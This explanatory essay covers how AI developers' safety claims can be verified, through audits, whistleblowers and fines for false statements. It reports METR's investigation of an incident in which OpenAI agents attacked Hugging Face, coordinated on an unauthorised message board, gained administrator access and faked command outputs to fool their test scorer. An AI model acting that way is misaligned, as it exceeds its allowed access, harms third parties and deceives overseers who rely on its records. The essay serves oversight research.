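Across all the pollutants measured, auditors under the old rules falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new rules cut this by about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so better auditors taking the better-paid work can't explain the change. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, as the 39% in the table suggests.

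Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The share of readings that met the limit barely changed.

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They also argue that the rules depend on each other. With random checks alone, for example, an auditor known for leniency would still attract more clients.

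### Auditors whom developers choose

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The conflict of interest is similar in AI, because a developer that chooses its own auditor can drop one that writes an unwelcome report. The experiment is also a reason not to rely on certification and rotation, because the rules already included both when auditors were inventing readings.

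The remedies would be harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of similar plants. There are only a few frontier developers, and few organisations can evaluate their models, so randomly assigning auditors might mean choosing among three that all hope to work with the same companies. A regulator could at least collect a levy from developers and pay the auditors itself.

Repeat measurements would work for some AI audits. If an auditor tested a model on 50 sets of dangerous requests, a second team could choose ten of those sets at random after the auditor had filed its results, then rerun them on the same committed weights. No similar check exists for an auditor's opinion on whether managers listen to their safety staff, and two honest auditors could easily disagree about that.

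The regulator also has to act on what the auditors find. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the plants in the study at least once. Plant operators therefore had a reason to care when their audits became more accurate.

A developer that can refuse the next investigation has some influence over the current one, even if it pays the auditor nothing. METR took no payment for investigating OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It said that its work relies on strong relationships with AI companies, and that while drafting its report it was conscious that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of its judgement calls, although it stands by its conclusions.

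### What METR could check at OpenAI

METR's investigation shows how much outsiders can learn from a cooperative developer's records. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Their main sources were a copy of the unauthorised message board the agents had used to coordinate, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

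OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection in a draft, OpenAI invited them back to examine 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. It chose these with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board during the incident, which gave it much less room to choose which agents outsiders would see.

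To test whether the new set was complete, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had small gaps, it estimated that its records covered a little over 90% of that activity.

This was a form of reconciliation, but both records came from OpenAI. If someone had removed an agent from the transcripts and its messages from the board, the comparison would not have revealed it. METR relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, and saw no sign that they weren't. It also had one independent record, Hugging Face's account of when the agents lost access to its systems, and the transcripts agreed with it.

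The agents had also falsified some of the records while trying to trick the program that scored their test. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small experiments that were easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

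Similar doubts applied to the message board. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after its agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the messages. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the record significantly, but it had no transcripts from those last days to check.

The Decoder reported that METR has separately listed the access a thorough investigation would need. The table compares that list with the access METR had at OpenAI.

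| Access that METR says is needed | Access it had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Read complete transcripts or recreate the situations | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |

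The investigation's main limitation was its lack of access to the model involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model was mainly responsible for the incident, so the investigators could read what that model had done but could not test whether it would do it again. They also had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves.

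Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR also depended on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of that model. The investigators caught it making several mistakes and sometimes adopting the point of view of the agents it was describing. They did not notice it lying, but said they might not have noticed if it had.

None of this suggests that OpenAI misled anyone. It opened its records to outsiders within weeks and twice gave them more data when they raised concerns. But this access was voluntary, and a developer with something to hide could choose not to invite outsiders in.

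### Audits that developers promise or must undergo

A legal right of access would solve that problem. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a draft of SB 53 would have required developers to undergo annual audits from 2030, giving the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not include this requirement. It does require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. Illinois took up the idea of annual audits in 2026.

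If a developer knows the dates and scope of an annual audit in advance, it can prepare a tidy set of records for the visit. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company for long periods, would make that harder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

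An evaluator who spends a long time with a safety team may come to see its problems as the team does. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. A regulator could limit this risk by rotating evaluators and having someone else repeat part of their work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

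Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. How well it guards against false records will depend on who chooses the auditor, which records the auditor can demand, and whether anyone outside the company sees an unfavourable report.

Audits vary widely in depth. In January 2026 a group led by Miles Brundage, a co-author of the verification study by Baker and colleagues, proposed grading them on four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification intended to withstand deception by the company. METR's six days at OpenAI, using records that the company supplied, would probably fall near the bottom of this scale. That was adequate for understanding the agents' behaviour, which was METR's purpose, but a regulator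 that suspected the developer of falsifying the transcripts would need more assurance.

### What insiders know

An employee can tell a regulator things that no log contains. In the running example, an engineer might know that a second training run took place in another building, that a manager asked for a month of work to be filed under "research", or that the team ran a safety test 27 times. An employee may also know why something happened, which could settle whether an altered logger was the result of fraud or a bug.

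Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as two layers of verification. Both are fairly simple and have precedents, so a regulator could start using them before the technical methods are ready. Their main weakness is that nobody knows how well they would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

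A falsification is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If n people know and each has an independent probability r of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at only 2%, that chance is about 10% for five people and about 64% for fifty. Even 10% exceeds the 8.3% needed to deter the company with a turnover of €20 billion, if the regulator can confirm what the whistleblower says. But people who took part in the same fraud are unlikely to decide independently, since they share the same bonuses and fear of prosecution. A developer can also keep the group small. A secret training run on thousands of chips would need many people, but one engineer could alter a logging program.

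An employee's report still needs checking, because the employee may have misunderstood what they saw or may hold a grudge. Inspectors may use it mainly to decide where to look. A regulator that knows which week to examine can demand that week's records instead of hoping a random sample will include them.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. AGORA's copy defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, and may take it to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee sues and shows that reporting probably contributed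 to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

These protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who maintains the chip logs might be the first to notice a false reading but would probably fall outside that group. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53. The California State Assembly's later analysis shows that legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protection. This gap is significant because contractors may run a company's data centre or grade its safety tests.

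The EU's whistleblower directive is broader, covering contractors, suppliers' staff and former employees as well as current ones. Since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly applied to breaches of the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports through an online tool since November 2025. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations of federal law.

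Legal protection may not be enough to persuade insiders to speak up. Someone who leaves an AI company may give up shares worth millions, and a court case could take years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. California could not offer much by paying the same percentages, because its fines for AI developers are small.

### The price of a false statement

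SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their published safety framework. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version allowed $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that made a false statement about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing this fine.

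Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a general-purpose model provider for negligently or intentionally supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if the provider broke no other rule. If a logger recorded 4% for a chip running at 40%, the Commission would not have to prove that anyone intended the error, provided the developer should have noticed it.

High-risk AI systems come under a different scale of fines, and the rules for them begin to apply in December 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) gives the maximum fine for misleading national authorities as €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching most of the underlying duties is €15 million or 3%, so misleading authorities about a breach usually carries a lower maximum fine than the breach itself.

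This can make lying cheaper than telling the truth. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion has broken a rule and the regulator asks about it. If the company tells the truth, it pays B, the fine for the breach. If it lies and the regulator finds out, it pays B plus F, the fine for the false statement. If the regulator doesn't find out, it pays nothing. Telling the truth is cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery exceeds B / (B + F). The table assumes maximum fines.

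| Rules | Fine for the breach | Extra fine for the lie | Chance of discovery must exceed | The same, if a confession halves the fine for the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | €600 million | €200 million | 75% | 38% |
| EU, general-purpose models | €600 million | €600 million | 50% | 25% |
| California, one violation | $1 million | $1 million | 50% | 25% |

The middle row assumes that the Commission can impose both fines in full. Article 101 has no provision for this, and if a single maximum covered both breaches, lying would not increase the total fine. The last column suggests that a regulator can make honesty worthwhile without catching more liars by fining developers much less for breaches they report themselves.

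There has been little enforcement so far. The Commission could not fine general-purpose model providers until August 2026, and it does not appear to have announced a fine. No one appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

The first public accusation under California's SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law asks a company only to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about following it. OpenAI said it had complied. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

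A dispute like this is hard to settle from outside, because a company writes its own framework and can argue about what it means. The Attorney General would need internal records showing what safety measures the company took and what its staff believed the framework required. A week after the accusation, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The investigation he discussed concerned sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, rather than false statements about safety.
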